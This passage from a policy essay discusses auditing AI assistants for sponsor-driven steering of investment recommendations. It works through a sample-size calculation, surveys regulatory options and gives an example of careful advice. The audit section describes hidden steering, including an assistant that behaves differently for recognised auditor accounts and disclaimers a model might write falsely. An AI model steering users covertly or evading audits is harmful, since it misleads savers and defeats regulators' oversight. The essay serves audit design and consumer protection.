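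### How to audit an assistant for steering

An auditor could test whether a sponsor affects ChatGPT's recommendations by asking two versions of the system the same questions. In one, a fund company would be an active sponsor, and the advertising system would be connected to the assistant as usual. In the other, the auditor would remove the sponsor but keep the model, date, tools and user profiles the same. People who did not know which version had produced an answer would record whether it recommended the sponsor's fund.

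Only the provider can switch its real commercial systems on and off, so it would have to run the audit or give an outsider access. An outside researcher can put a sponsor into the model's instructions, as Wu and colleagues did with airlines, but that shows how the model responds to an order to favour a sponsor, not whether the provider has given one.

Suppose the assistant recommends the sponsor's fund in 20% of answers without the sponsorship, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 25%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual formula for the number of conversations in each group, or arm, is:

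n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.25. The value of z₁ for a 5% two-sided test is 1.96, and the value of z₂ for 80% power is 0.84. So:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The auditor needs about 1,090 conversations per arm, or 2,180 in total. At ten cents each, they would cost about $220, so their price is not a good reason to skip the audit. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would take about 25,600 conversations per arm, which might still be worthwhile for an assistant with millions of users.

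The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. Models often give the same answer to a repeated question, so asking one question 1,090 times would reveal little about the answers to other questions. The auditor should write 1,090 different profiles and test each one on both versions. Comparing the two answers for each profile can reduce the number of profiles needed. If the sponsorship caused 7% of answers to switch to the sponsor's fund, and 2% switched away by chance, about 280 profiles would be enough to detect the five-point difference.

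A statistically insignificant result would not prove that the assistant does not steer users. If the assistant recommended the fund in exactly 20% of 1,090 independent conversations in each arm, the true difference could still plausibly be as large as 3.4 percentage points in either direction. Twelve monthly audits of an honest assistant would also have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a regulator should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

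The audit would miss several kinds of steering:

- A provider may have trained the model to favour the sponsor. Switching off the advertising system would not remove the bias, so both arms would show it.
- The assistant may recommend the sponsor's fund no more often but add more warnings to its rivals or leave out the cheapest one. The auditor would have to compare the descriptions and the lists as well.
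- It may encourage people to trade more often without recommending any sponsor's product.
- It may steer only some users. A rise of 25 points among the wealthiest fifth would look like a five-point rise overall, and a smaller effect on them could disappear in the average.
- A dishonest provider could recognise the auditor's accounts and turn the steering off for them.

The audit also measures loyalty but not care, so an assistant could pass even if it recommended the same unsuitable fund to the woman with $80,000 in both versions.

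### Options for regulators

The FCA currently prefers to rely on disclaimers alone for general-purpose assistants. Disclaimers are quick and cheap to introduce, and nobody loses access to answers. Well-worded disclaimers can also correct false beliefs about legal protection, but there is little evidence that they protect people from bad advice.

Providers could be banned from showing ads beside personal recommendations. OpenAI had a similar default until April 2026, and Claude carries no ads. A ban would be easy for users to understand and would stop an ad from looking like the next step in the advice. The main objection is that providers might earn less from free users and give them a weaker model. The effect should be small if the ban applies only to recommendations, since most conversations have nothing to do with investing. But the ban would not change the quality of the advice.

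Duties could depend on what an assistant does, so that one that recommended investments would have to meet basic duties of care and loyalty, whatever its maker called it. Foster and Sherman's letter raised this possibility for AI trading agents, and Britain's Designated Activities Regime could support such rules. This option addresses the harm most directly, but its effect depends on what triggers the duties. If using someone's personal details triggered them, providers could avoid the duties by not asking for any.

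It would be better for the duties to apply when the assistant recommends a product or type of product to someone who asks what to do with her own money. In the United States, this rule would be open to a stronger free-speech challenge, because it would cover some answers that the assistant would give to anyone. Congress could reduce that risk by having the duties enforced after advice is given, without requiring permission beforehand.

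**Full registration** would give users a supervised firm and, in Britain, access to the ombudsman. Fatchett's argument that chatbots already give regulated advice in Britain suggests that their providers need authorisation. The objection is that rules for investment firms don't suit a product that also helps with homework, and that a provider might respond by refusing all questions about investing. It could instead set up a registered subsidiary for personal recommendations and leave the main assistant to give general information. Large companies could afford registration more easily than start-ups, so requiring it might also reduce competition.

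Britain's targeted support regime already lets licensed firms make suggestions without a full assessment. Regulators could similarly let assistants recommend diversified, low-cost funds after a few compulsory questions, provided that the provider took no commission. This would preserve cheap help for people who cannot afford an adviser. Critics could fairly object that poorer savers would get less protection, and that their finances are not always simple. Someone about to retire, or with expensive debt or an unusual tax problem, would need more questions or a referral to a person.

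The lighter regime and duties based on function would work well together, because the duties would apply to every provider and the regime would make them affordable to meet in ordinary cases. Mills also recommended developing a trusted public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability. This service could help people if commercial assistants withdrew, but they would have to find it and choose it over an assistant they already use. In the review's research, about 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice.

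### A better answer to the $80,000 question

Under the standard described here, ChatGPT would ask the woman with $80,000 about her plans, debts, other savings, type of account and ability to bear a loss before naming a fund.

Suppose she replies that she is 61, will retire in four years, and owes $6,000 on a card at 22%. Her money is in an ordinary savings account and she has no other savings. She spends about $3,000 a month, and Social Security will cover most of that after she retires. She could afford to lose about $10,000. ChatGPT could then write:

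> I'd pay off the card first, because it costs you about $1,320 a year and no fund is guaranteed to earn that much on $6,000. You would have $74,000 left, and I'd keep about $12,000 of it in savings for emergencies. For the other $62,000, you could consider putting about 30% ($18,600) in a broad, low-cost share index fund and the rest in short-term government bonds or insured savings. If shares fell by a third, you would lose about $6,200. With half the money in shares, you would lose about $10,300, slightly more than you said you could afford. A good adviser might choose a somewhat different split. I don't know your tax rate or whether your employer matches retirement contributions. If it does, I'd try to get the full match before investing elsewhere.

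ChatGPT could follow this with a few suitable funds, listed by yearly fee, without an ad. Below the answer, OpenAI would state that it earned nothing from her choice and was responsible for the advice, and would tell her how to ask a person to review it. OpenAI should add those statements from its own records, because a language model could write them even if they were false.

If she had replied, "Just give me the name of a fund," ChatGPT could have said that it did not know enough to recommend one. It could still have told her that it is usually better to pay off high-interest debts before investing, and that she should not put much of the money she will need within a few years into shares.
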